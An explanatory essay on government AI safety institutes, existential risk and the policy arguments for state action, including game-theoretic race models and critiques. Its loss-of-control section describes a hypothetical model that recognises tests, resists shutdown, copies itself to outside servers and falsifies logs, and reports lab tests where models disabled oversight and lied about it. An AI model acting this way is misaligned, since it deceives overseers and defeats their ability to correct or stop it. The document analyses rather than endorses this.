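# Government AI safety bodies and the politics of acting on existential risk

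## What are government AI safety bodies, and what is existential risk?

Government AI safety bodies are public organisations that examine the risks of the most capable artificial intelligence systems and advise ministers, officials and companies about them. A few can also compel companies to act. Britain and the United States announced the first two specialised institutes in November 2023, and by October 2024 seven jurisdictions had a body of this kind. Most of their daily work concerns familiar harms such as hacking, fraud and weapons. But the British government also asked its institute to examine the much larger risk that people might lose control of advanced AI, with irreversible consequences.

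### Existential risk, misuse and loss of control

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Because the loss must be permanent, a pandemic that killed a hundred million people, though among the worst events in history, would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild. A tyranny that people could never remove might well be one, even if most of humanity survived.

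UK ministers used milder language in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), writing that some experts feared a loss of control "with potentially catastrophic and permanent consequences", which describes existential risk without using the term. In the foreword, Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, applied the word "existential" to AI's benefits, saying she hoped to capture "the existential upsides of AI".

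The systems at issue are frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Governments used similar language in the Bletchley Declaration, which they signed at a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) quotes the declaration's definition: models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Because that definition depends on the current date, a model that was at the frontier in 2023 no longer is. Each new frontier model therefore has to be tested to find out what it can do, preferably before its public release. Testing before release is called pre-deployment evaluation.

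One way such a model could lead to disaster is misuse, where a person sets out to do harm and the model helps. People with no training in biology who want to start an epidemic have been held back largely by a lack of expertise, which a model could supply by answering expert questions and correcting mistakes. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models after their own tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Those test results are only weak evidence that the models would give such help. Even a successful attack would count as existential only if it killed nearly everyone or left the survivors unable to recover.

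Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. It can happen without anyone intending harm. Bengio and colleagues set three conditions for it: the system has abilities that could undermine human control, it tends to use them that way, and people have put it somewhere it can do damage.

For example, a company might train a model to manage its computing centres and reward it for keeping services running. The reward only approximates what the company wants, and the model learns to prevent every interruption, including a shutdown by its own operators. It recognises tests and behaves well in them. Once it runs real machines, with permission to rent more, it copies itself to outside servers and falsifies its logs. When the operators switch off the original, the copies keep running. This would still be far from an existential catastrophe,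 which would require the copies to gain so much control over infrastructure, money or weapons that no government could undo it.

Parts of this scenario have already occurred in laboratory tests. Bengio and colleagues describe models that, when instructed to reach a goal "at all costs", disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. In another test, experimenters presented some code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) as the model's own, and the model copied them to new servers. A simpler experiment shows how an AI system can learn a goal that nobody intended. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. These settings were contrived, so the results show that the behaviour is possible, but not how often it would occur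 in ordinary use.

Experts disagree about the full scenario. Some find human extinction plausible, while others argue that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Much of the disagreement is about forecasts, which laboratory results from present models do little to settle. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems posed no immediate risk of this kind. But by September there had been "alarming reports of AI systems eluding their makers' control" (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Such incidents are serious, but they fall well short of a world in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

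In a slower version, which Bengio and colleagues call passive loss of control, people hand over so many decisions to AI that they can no longer take them back, even though no system resists them.

### Four kinds of body

Newspapers tend to call all the relevant organisations "AI safety agencies". They differ a great deal in what they can do.

A testing body employs technical staff who examine models. The best-known example is Britain's AI Safety Institute (UK AISI), renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its founding paper listed four early subjects for tests: abilities that help criminals and attackers, effects on society, the strength of a model's safeguards, and abilities that bear on loss of control, such as deceiving operators or replicating without help. The UK government also wrote that the institute was "not a regulator", would not designate any system as safe and would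 not be responsible for decisions to release one. So if its staff find something dangerous, they can warn the company and the minister, but the company can still release the model.

A temporary task force is a group that a government gathers quickly for a particular purpose. It can consult, coordinate departments and make recommendations, and any influence it has comes from the leader who set it up. An American example is the "Super Intelligence Force", which President Donald Trump announced in October 2026 under the national intelligence director, Jay Clayton. It is to approach consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, among others, according to the Associated Press in *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The name reflects an order Trump had just signed that replaced the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence",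 as the White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). In official American usage, the phrase now means AI in general and does not imply a machine that surpasses humans.

An expert advisory panel weighs evidence that others have produced. The panel behind the *International AI Safety Report*, for instance, consists of nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. They gave only technical feedback, and neither the panel nor the report endorses any policy. Such panels have no laboratories and no right of access to unreleased models. They can tell a government where specialists from many countries agree and disagree.

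A regulator, such as the European Union's AI Office, has legal powers to demand information and enforce obligations, and a company that refuses breaks the law. American car safety officials crash vehicles into walls, publish the results and then prescribe national safety standards, as ABC News pointed out in its account of the American AI testing body. An AI testing body runs tests and sometimes publishes the results, but it cannot prescribe standards.

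Some organisations fit more than one of these categories. The AI Office also has a safety unit and evaluates models itself, so in 2024 it had the authority of a regulator and also did the work of a testing body.

### The first institutes, as they stood in 2024

Araujo and colleagues gave the fullest early description of the testing bodies, based on a survey in the summer and autumn of 2024. They found institutes or near equivalents in Britain, the United States, Japan, the EU, Canada, France and Singapore. They grouped the British, American and Japanese ones as a "first wave" because all three grew out of the process that led to Bletchley and closely resembled each other.

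All three institutes were part of government. The British one belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the American one to a standards agency inside the Department of Commerce, and the Japanese one to an agency of the economy ministry. Technical specialists formed the core of each institute. The institutes had no regulatory powers, and they concentrated on the safety of advanced models, leaving most other AI policy to other departments.

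Araujo and colleagues also found that the institutes had three functions in common. The institutes did research, mostly practical work on how to measure dangerous abilities. They helped develop standards, the rules and test procedures that companies and other governments can adopt. And they cooperated, acting as go-betweens for governments, companies and academics. Evaluations were central to all three functions, because a good test is a piece of research, can become a standard, and gives two governments something definite to exchange.

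The institutes also differed in their funding and work. Britain had committed £100 million until 2030 and the United States $10 million for 2024/25, while Araujo and colleagues could not establish a figure for Japan. Only the British institute had published substantial results from its evaluations. The Japanese institute had announced that it would do no research and development of its own and planned to draw on its partners' tests. "Technical" therefore covered both a laboratory and something closer to a clearing house. Araujo and colleagues grouped these institutes because they were alike, so the shared features describe this group and not what every such body must be.

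Araujo and colleagues thought that leaving out regulatory powers mostly helped the institutes, because without them an institute could stay small, hire quickly, avoid political fights and keep companies willing to cooperate. However, access to models then depends on that willingness. In 2024 journalists reported that some companies were not cooperating with UK AISI, which the institute denied. Araujo and colleagues also record critics' complaints that the institutes neglected bias and fairness, that they duplicated existing standards organisations, and that closeness to industry could compromise their judgement. Araujo and colleagues accepted that a single agency with both expertise and legal powers might write better rules.

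This describes the institutes as they were in 2024, and Araujo and colleagues called it a "simplified snapshot". Two of the three institutes have since dropped "safety" from their names. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and later the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

### Policy buy-in and policy instruments

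These bodies exist only if politicians want them to. Policy buy-in is the willingness of politicians and officials to commit money, authority and political credit to a problem. It comes in degrees. A speech about the dangers of AI is weak evidence of it, and what a government gives up is better evidence. In June 2026, after a postponement, Trump signed an order that encouraged developers to give the American government and some infrastructure operators access to advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology in *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). So there was buy-in for early access, but only for voluntary access and a shorter period.

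A policy instrument is a tool that government uses to change behaviour. The main ones for AI are listed below, roughly from least to most coercive.

1. **Funding.** Government pays for research or for a testing body. No company has to do anything differently.
2. **Guidance and standards.** Officials publish recommended practice, which companies may ignore unless a law refers to it.
3. **Voluntary commitments and testing.** Companies promise precautions or open their models to government testers, and can later change their minds.
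4. **Disclosure rules.** Companies must report certain facts, such as test results or accidents, but remain free to carry on.
5. **Audits.** Outsiders with a legal right of access check what a company has done.
6. **Liability.** Courts make companies pay for harm. The threat of the bill is supposed to make them careful beforehand, though it means little for a disaster that leaves nobody to sue.
7. **Licences.** A company needs permission before it may train or release a model.
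8. **Prohibition.** The state forbids an activity outright.

Treaties have no fixed place in this order because they bind states first, and they can commit those states to anything from shared research to a ban.

The White House unveiled an accord with the AI industry in September 2026. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with companies instead of regulating them. ABC News noted in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies' compliance.

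A voluntary measure can also be backed by a legal one. Under the EU's AI Act, as Araujo and colleagues described the plan in 2024, companies could choose whether to follow a code of practice. Those that did would be presumed to comply with the law, while the rest would have to prove compliance by more burdensome means.

### Timeline, 2023 to 2026

Araujo and colleagues supply most of the dates for 2023 and 2024. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) is the source for the American measures of 2025. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) and Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* give the publication dates of two expert reports from 2026. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) is the source for the earliest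 dated use of the name CAISSI.

- **April 2023:** Britain announces its Foundation Model Taskforce.
- **September 2023:** The group becomes the Frontier AI Taskforce.
- **October 2023:** President Joe Biden signs an executive order on safe AI.
- **1–2 November 2023:** Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.
- **November 2023:** Britain and the United States announce their AI Safety Institutes.
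- **Early 2024:** The EU launches its AI Office.
- **February 2024:** Japan establishes its AI Safety Institute.
- **21 May 2024:** Ten countries and the EU back an international network of institutes at the Seoul summit.
- **29 August 2024:** The US institute announces testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.
- **January 2025:** The first *International AI Safety Report* appears.
- **February 2025:** France hosts the AI Action Summit in Paris.
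- **February 2025:** UK AISI becomes the AI Security Institute.
- **June 2025:** The US AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI.
- **July 2025:** Trump releases an AI Action Plan.
- **December 2025:** Trump signs an order against differing state AI laws.
- **3 February 2026:** The second *International AI Safety Report* appears.
- **June 2026:** Trump signs the order on 30 days of pre-release access.
- **1 July 2026:** The UN's scientific panel on AI issues its preliminary report.
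- **29 September 2026:** The White House adopts the term "Super Intelligence" and unveils the industry accord.
- **4 October 2026:** Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force.
- **By 12 October 2026:** CAISI becomes CAISSI.
- **8 November 2026:** The Associated Press reports that CAISSI officials now answer informally to a White House office.

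## Why do researchers say existential risk needs governments?

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it by its release, according to Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, then the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as signatories, but no leader of Meta signed.

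The Center for AI Safety deliberately kept its *Statement on AI Risk* to one sentence. It explained in the preamble that experts found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a brief statement might make this easier. But the sentence gives no probability or mechanism and does not specify who should act, so someone who trusted companies to manage the risk alone could have signed it as readily as someone who wanted a treaty.

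Even if AI could kill everyone, it takes a further argument to show that governments must act. Researchers have offered four, based on competition between developers, harm to outsiders, the state's special knowledge and authority, and the time it takes to build institutions.

### Competition punishes caution

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures on 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later 1,171. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed, and so did Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The signatories thought companies might be close to automating AI research, with AI systems doing much of the work of building their successors, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government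 to support an international effort to develop the tools that a slowdown would require, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

Why ask a government, when so many of the people who build the models had signed? Because each company and each country, they wrote, faces "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration. In steps, the argument runs:

1. Care costs time, so a developer that takes care alone falls behind.
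2. Falling behind costs a developer more than it gains from its own caution.
3. Developers will therefore rush, even if all of them would prefer that everyone took care.
4. Therefore an outside authority has to change what rushing costs.

Amanda Askell and colleagues called this a collective action problem in 2019, in a passage quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). All would be better off if they cooperated, but each believes it does better by defecting.

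The table illustrates the mechanism with invented numbers. It shows what two developers earn when each chooses to be Careful or Fast.

| | Rival is Careful | Rival is Fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is Careful** | 3 each | developer 1, rival 4 |
| **Developer is Fast** | developer 4, rival 1 | 2 each |

If the rival is Careful, a developer gets 4 by being Fast and 3 by being Careful. If the rival is Fast, the developer gets 2 by being Fast and 1 by being Careful. Being Fast is better by 1 either way, so the developer does not need to guess what its rival will do. Both go Fast and get 2 each, although they could have had 3 each if both had been Careful.

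A government could fine every Fast developer 2. If inspectors always catch the offender, going Fast earns 1 less than being Careful. If they catch it with probability *p*, the expected fine is 2*p*, and the developer will stay Fast as long as 2*p* is less than 1. The fine therefore works only if the chance of detection is above 50%. At 60%, the average fine is 1.2, so a Fast developer earns 2.8 against a Careful rival and 0.8 against a Fast one, in both cases less than it would earn by being Careful. At 30%, the average fine is 0.6. Both developers still go Fast and earn 1.4 each instead of 2, so the government collects money without making anyone safer.

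Testing without a penalty also fails, because a developer known to be Fast still earns the extra 1. UK AISI was in roughly this position, since its staff could warn but not punish. A larger fine can partly make up for poor detection (a fine of 10 works if the chance of detection is above 10%), but no fine works if inspectors cannot tell Careful from Fast.

The example leaves out a lot, most importantly rivals abroad. Suppose the second developer is in a country without the fine, and detection at home is certain. The home developer now does best by being Careful, while the foreign one still does best by being Fast. They earn 1 and 4 respectively, whereas each would have earned 2 without the fine. There is now one Fast developer instead of two, but it is in the lead and beyond the reach of the law. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise says that regulation can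 sometimes control a race to the bottom, but that this is hard beyond a sovereign state's borders, and that the Trump administration is among the critics of regulation who cite the danger of losing ground. So the competition argument supports national rules only where the leading developers are at home, or where other countries adopt similar rules. This is presumably why the employees asked for an international effort.

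The example also describes a single choice, whereas real developers watch one another for years and could all suffer in the same disaster. Could they restrain each other without a government? In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two profit-seeking companies that choose at every moment how fast to advance, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower speed. Whenever the leading company gets ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

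The companies race if that risk is low and pace themselves if it is high, which means that a leader who is far enough ahead of safety stops and waits. At intermediate levels of risk, both behaviours are stable, so two companies could end up racing when they might as easily have paced themselves.

If the two companies start level with safety research, they earn more by pacing together than by racing together only if the disaster hazard of racing is at least (1 − *g*) × *k*. Here *k* is the rate at which profits grow when both race, and *g* is the speed of safety research as a share of top development speed. If *k* is 20% a year and *g* is one half, pacing gives growth of 10% a year, and the companies prefer it only if the hazard of racing is 10% a year or more. These inputs are made up, but the example shows that self-interest can produce restraint, though it may take an alarming level of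 danger.

Restraint is also harder if companies can hide what they have built. Fudenberg and Koh show that a longer lag between a company's internal progress and its public release makes cheating more attractive, because the cheat can build a larger lead before its rival responds. So even where companies want to cooperate, governments have a role in finding out what each has built in private. People who fall behind may be the hardest to restrain. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants responded to their opponent's previous move, and that those who were losing were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Players in a laboratory game are not companies, but the simple table would not have predicted that losing players would behave differently.

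Amodei disputes premise 2, at least in part. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a "race to the top", in which a company with responsible practices attracts the best recruits, and competitors copy the practices to win the recruits back. In the example, a reputation for care worth more than 1 would make Careful the better choice. Amodei founded his company on this theory, so he has an obvious interest in it. Yet he also calls the commercial race to the bottom very real, and he now wants legislation. He had written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that capabilities were advancing too fast for risk prevention to keep up. Karpf (2026) wrote a hostile response to that essay, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, but agreed that competition makes the risks worse. Karpf objected that Amodei's company was winning the race and that the industry should not be policing itself.

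### The harm falls on people outside the companies

Suppose the companies stopped competing, either by merging or by agreeing on common precautions, as *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* recommends. Would governments still have anything to do?

Ian Hogarth, who chaired the British taskforce that preceded UK AISI, thought so. It felt deeply wrong, he wrote in 2023, that decisions which might affect every life on Earth lay with "a small group of private companies without democratic oversight". Miotti (2025), in *Taking control*, quotes the passage. (Miotti wrote the paper for the governments that were about to meet at Bletchley in 2023, although the posted copy bears a later date.) One can turn Hogarth's complaint into an argument with no rivals in it:

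1. An AI catastrophe would fall mostly on people who do not own the company, do not work for it and never agreed to the risk.
2. A company weighs its own losses, and it cannot lose more than everything it has.
3. Therefore a company left to itself will accept more risk than the public would.

Even a developer with no competitors can gain by acting in a way that harms society. Suppose a single developer earns 6 by being Careful and 7 by being Fast, but being Fast causes everyone else an expected loss of 5. By choosing Fast, the developer gains 1 and society as a whole loses 4.

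Economists call a cost of this kind an externality. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) presents a model that separates the externality from the contest for first place and from the ordinary preference for money now over money later. This matters for policy because a pact between companies could end the contest and leave the externality unchanged. Fudenberg and Koh assume that the companies would lose only their future profits in a disaster. With the illustrative numbers above, the two companies in the model would prefer joint racing at a hazard of 8% a year, however many outsiders the disaster might kill. Pacing would be easier to sustain if the companies took account of some of the social loss.

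Extinction is an unusual externality because the chief executive would die along with everybody else. This weakens premise 2 and may explain why so many executives signed the 2023 statement. But an executive who gives full weight to their own death and those of family and friends still leaves out some eight billion other people. Hogarth's complaint was also partly about consent, since even a company that judged the risk perfectly would be deciding on behalf of people who had not asked it to.

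### State secrets and the power to compel

The case for a government role so far would be satisfied by any authority with a fine to impose. A further argument turns on what only states have:

1. To judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon of mass destruction, testers may have to compare its answers with knowledge that states keep secret.
2. To stop a dangerous model in an emergency, somebody must be able to give an order that the company cannot refuse.
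3. Only the state can lawfully do both.
4. Therefore the state must take part in testing and hold a power of last resort.

Premise 1 follows from secrecy. If a model produces a detailed account of a nuclear weapon, the company's staff may be unable to tell an accurate answer from a plausible mistake, because they cannot look up the real design. Officials with the right clearance can check the account against that design.

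Miotti wanted governments to build a "kill switch" consisting of officials who monitor AI development, an alarm, and the authority to halt a training run or withdraw a model from use. National security and intelligence experts would help design it because they have experience with emergency plans. Officials would hold a drill every few months. They might imagine that users had found a way to launch dangerous cyberattacks with ChatGPT, and arrange with OpenAI to take it offline for a few minutes.

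In 2023 Anthropic published a "responsible scaling policy", a set of voluntary commitments to test models for dangerous abilities and add safeguards as those abilities grew. Miotti objected that such a policy presumes a model is safe until a tester shows otherwise, whereas companies in other dangerous industries have to make the case for safety. He also pointed out that the policy let Anthropic break its commitments if it judged that a competitor was creating an unacceptable risk. If he is right, Anthropic could abandon its commitments when competition is fiercest.

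*Taking control* contains three main proposals:

- **An international laboratory.** Governments would found a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), the only place in the world where anyone could develop artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with human-level ability across most tasks.
- **A cap on computing power.** Nobody outside MAGIC could train a model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, which Miotti put at around the size of ChatGPT. Below a lower "danger threshold", developers could carry on as before.
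- **Proof of safety in advance.** Between the two thresholds, a developer would need to satisfy a regulator that its model was safe before building it.

Miotti acknowledged that experts do not know how to demonstrate that a powerful model is safe, as the last of these would require. Until they learn, such a rule would work much like a ban. The timetable was also ambitious. One country would go first, and most of the major AI powers would sign a treaty within a year of the Bletchley summit. In July 2026, the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* wrote that the world still lacked the tools to control the pace.

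The argument combines secret knowledge with power over companies, but a government can share its secret knowledge with testers without giving them any such power. That knowledge is useful for assessing misuse, especially involving weapons. It is much less useful for assessing loss of control, because the company that trained the model probably knows more about it than any ministry does.

### Institutions take time to build

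"Pandemics were not on the public's radar before COVID-19," said Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, when the extinction statement came out. He wanted institutions in place early "so that AI risks don't catch us off guard". The reasoning is short:

1. In an AI emergency a government will need people who understand the models, tests that work and access to the companies.
2. These take longer to assemble than an emergency is likely to allow.
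3. Therefore governments should start before they know how serious the danger is.

Many politicians have concluded from the same uncertainty that they should wait for evidence of the danger before acting. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that evidence does not turn up on its own. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a web assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong, so other developers could not learn from it. A good record can also mislead people. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it, and those successes helped engineers to discount the warnings.

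Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone a ban, but they think it is a reason to adopt reporting rules sooner, because those rules give governments the information they lack.

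They list 15 goals of the second kind. Governments would set up institutes to study risks and evaluate systems. Developers would register frontier models and document their intended behaviour and basic specifications. They would also assess each model's risks, commission an independent assessment and publish a plan for reducing the dangers. Other documents would cover monitoring after release, security, computing power and shutdown procedures. Authorities would see all the documents, the public would see redacted versions, and courts could compare a defendant's precautions with those of its peers. The remaining goals are labels on AI-generated content, protection for whistleblowers and prompt reporting of incidents.

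By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully met nine of the 15 goals and partly met five. Britain and the United States, which created the first testing bodies, had each met only one, by having an institute. US officials had proposed partial versions of two others.

Casper and colleagues compare arguments against acting on AI with earlier ones about tobacco and fossil fuels. They print three warnings against acting too soon, without naming the sources, and ask the reader to guess where each came from. One is from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about smoking in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and one from a 2024 letter by members of Congress who opposed a Californian AI bill. They also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who came to regret his part in the industry's campaign. He wrote that a demand for scientific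 proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay".

The comparison with tobacco shows that calls for more evidence can serve an industry, but not that they are doing so now, because people who are right to wait use much the same words as people who are wrong to wait. The cases also differ, since tobacco companies denied that their product was deadly, while the heads of three leading AI companies signed a warning about extinction. Casper and colleagues' case for process rules does not depend on the comparison, or on anyone in the industry having acted in bad faith. They argue that the paperwork would be a small burden and the information would be valuable. They answer the objection that the rules would create too much work by pointing out that developers had already promised to do several of the more burdensome things on the list, so the extra work would often be small. Another objection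 is that the reports could lead to stricter laws, and they reply that this would be because the contents had persuaded legislators.

### Is the case for existential risk too weak?

All four arguments assume there is a risk worth acting on. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts that anyone has shown this well enough. He writes that political concern about existential risk from AI has reached an unprecedented level and should have a correspondingly strong argument behind it.

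Thorstad disputes the claim that advanced AI systems will seek power over people. Its defenders usually begin from instrumental convergence, the idea that some things are useful for almost any goal. An AI system whose goal is to cure diseases and one whose goal is to win at chess could both use more computers, and neither can succeed if somebody switches it off. Thorstad replies by separating three claims. The weakest is that power would help most agents reach their goals. A stronger one is that many intelligent agents would actually pursue it. The argument for catastrophe depends on a much stronger claim still, that many would pursue power so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. Thorstad remarks that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things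 as well.

Thorstad considers whether training might produce systems that care about one goal and nothing else. He grants that training can go wrong. One agent, rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, learned to put a bucket over its head. But this was a very simple system, and he expects capable language models to understand what people mean. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was no longer among the best, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

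There is a mathematical version of the power-seeking argument too. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in a certain kind of model, most possible ways of assigning rewards favour keeping options open. Shutdown closes off every option, so most rewards favour avoiding it. Thorstad has three answers:

- **The theorem concerns the wrong thing.** A system that avoids shutdown does not thereby aim to disempower humanity.
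- **The problem may be easy to fix.** Designers could replace the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, in which it does nothing but count sheep. By the theorem's own way of counting, most agents would now choose to go there. If that seems absurd, then the counting was never a good guide to behaviour.
- **Most possible values are not likely values.** Shuffle a decent person's preferences at random and many of the results will favour robbing an old woman over helping her across the street. It does not follow that the person only narrowly escaped becoming a robber. Upbringing selects among values, and so does training.

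These are good objections to treating the leading arguments as proof, but Thorstad claims only that the arguments do not establish their conclusion, which leaves open how likely it is. His exchange with GPT-4o is weak evidence because a model's answer to a hypothetical question may not predict what it does with real tools. The laboratory tests in which models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism are some evidence that AI systems will pursue a degree of power, but they are far from showing power-seeking on a catastrophic scale.

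*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes how existential risk could also come from people using AI maliciously, not just from power-seeking. In 2022, researchers easily repurposed a drug-discovery AI system to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than any known agent. Thorstad's paper does not address malicious use, although even a terrible attack need not be existential.

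The most useful reply draws on the distinction between substantive and process rules. The strength of the argument a government needs depends on what it proposes to do. A worldwide cap on computing power would stop the most ambitious work in a large industry, so anyone who proposes it should give the public a far better argument than the ones Thorstad rebuts. A much weaker argument would justify an institute that studies whether the danger is real, and a government could accept his whole paper and still fund the research that would settle the question.

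### Does existential risk distract from present harms?

AI already reproduces prejudice in decisions about jobs and credit, spreads false information, and makes convincing fake pornography of real people. Many researchers who work on these problems suspect that talk of extinction draws money and attention away from their work. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, told readers to stop talking about tomorrow's doomsday "when AI poses risks today".

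Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) state the objection most fully in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. They write for AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on the social effects of automated systems. They say they take long-term risks seriously but reject a style of reasoning that they associate with effective altruism and longtermism. Effective altruism is a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, and longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should dominate present decisions.

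Loi and colleagues object to how existential risk is weighed against present harms. Multiplying even a 1% chance of extinction by all the generations who might otherwise have lived gives a product larger than any harm that people suffer today. But they argue that the 1% comes from expert opinion about something that has never happened, not from a measured frequency. The calculation also looks neutral but leaves out rights, which on many moral views nobody may trade away for a larger benefit elsewhere. They add that the conclusion benefits the industry, because a company can fund research on superintelligence and escape blame for what its products are doing now. They cite $336 million that one donor, Open Philanthropy, had directed to AI safety research.

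They also propose a causal chain in which human rights violations weaken democracy, weak democracies fail to coordinate, and states that cannot coordinate cannot deal with existential threats. They find this as plausible as the story about misaligned AI and think it gets less attention because it is harder to model. They admit that the claim of bias needs empirical research. But if they are right about the chain, work on present harms is also a way to reduce existential risk.

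Some of this criticism is persuasive, but none of the four arguments for government action depends on there being trillions of future people. The competition argument applies to any danger that care would reduce, and the deaths of everyone now alive would be bad enough to justify a good deal of prevention. The criticism is stronger against people who rank causes by expected value over the very long run than against someone who only wants a government to test models before their release.

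Swoboda and colleagues had examined an earlier and more popular form of the objection, which they reconstructed from newspaper articles and blog posts, one of them by Thorstad. The first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the debate, allows companies to frame public discussion around the future, and leads politicians to legislate for the future. The second is that if it has these effects, it distracts from present harms.

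Swoboda and colleagues found little support for either premise. ChatGPT itself is a simpler explanation for the surge in investment, and executives were prominent in policy debates long before anyone mentioned extinction. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems and vetoed the one on catastrophic risk. President Biden's 2023 order covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. The researchers accept that there may be some distraction, since a person worried about bias might work on cleaning training data while a person worried about extinction would work on something else. One of the researchers, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. The laws they cite are on the public record, but we can't know from such examples what legislators would have done if nobody had talked about extinction.

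An experiment can better address that question, at least for the public. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online surveys with 10,800 participants in all: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines and opening passages about existential risks from AI, another read about immediate risks, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Depending on the survey, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, or how much they would matter.

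The table shows how the existential headlines affected the ratings. The adjusted P value indicates how easily chance could have produced the result, and it is corrected for the number of hypotheses (69 across the three surveys). Researchers commonly want it below 0.05.

| Rating | Survey | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
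| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm and mostly did not make them less worried about immediate harm. The exception was in May, when worry about immediate harm fell by 0.42 points, as the distraction theory predicts. That fall narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the larger June survey did not reproduce it. In June, every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, including the group that had just read about catastrophe.

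So the evidence counts against the idea that ordinary readers can worry about only one thing, but it is much weaker evidence about institutions. Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions after people read a few headlines, while Loi and colleagues are complaining about grants, advisers and the attention of ministers. A budget is limited in a way that concern is not, and an institute that assigns its best engineers to loss of control cannot also assign them to discrimination in hiring.

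The two sides disagree less about policy than about philosophy. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) trace much of the quarrel to a disagreement about how likely uncontrollable AI is, and they find that both sides want strong regulation and support many of the same proposals. Both could support the 15 goals of Casper and colleagues, for example, because none is specific to a particular danger. A requirement to report serious incidents covers a discriminatory system as well as one that escapes its operators' control.

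## How did Britain create the first state body for AI safety?

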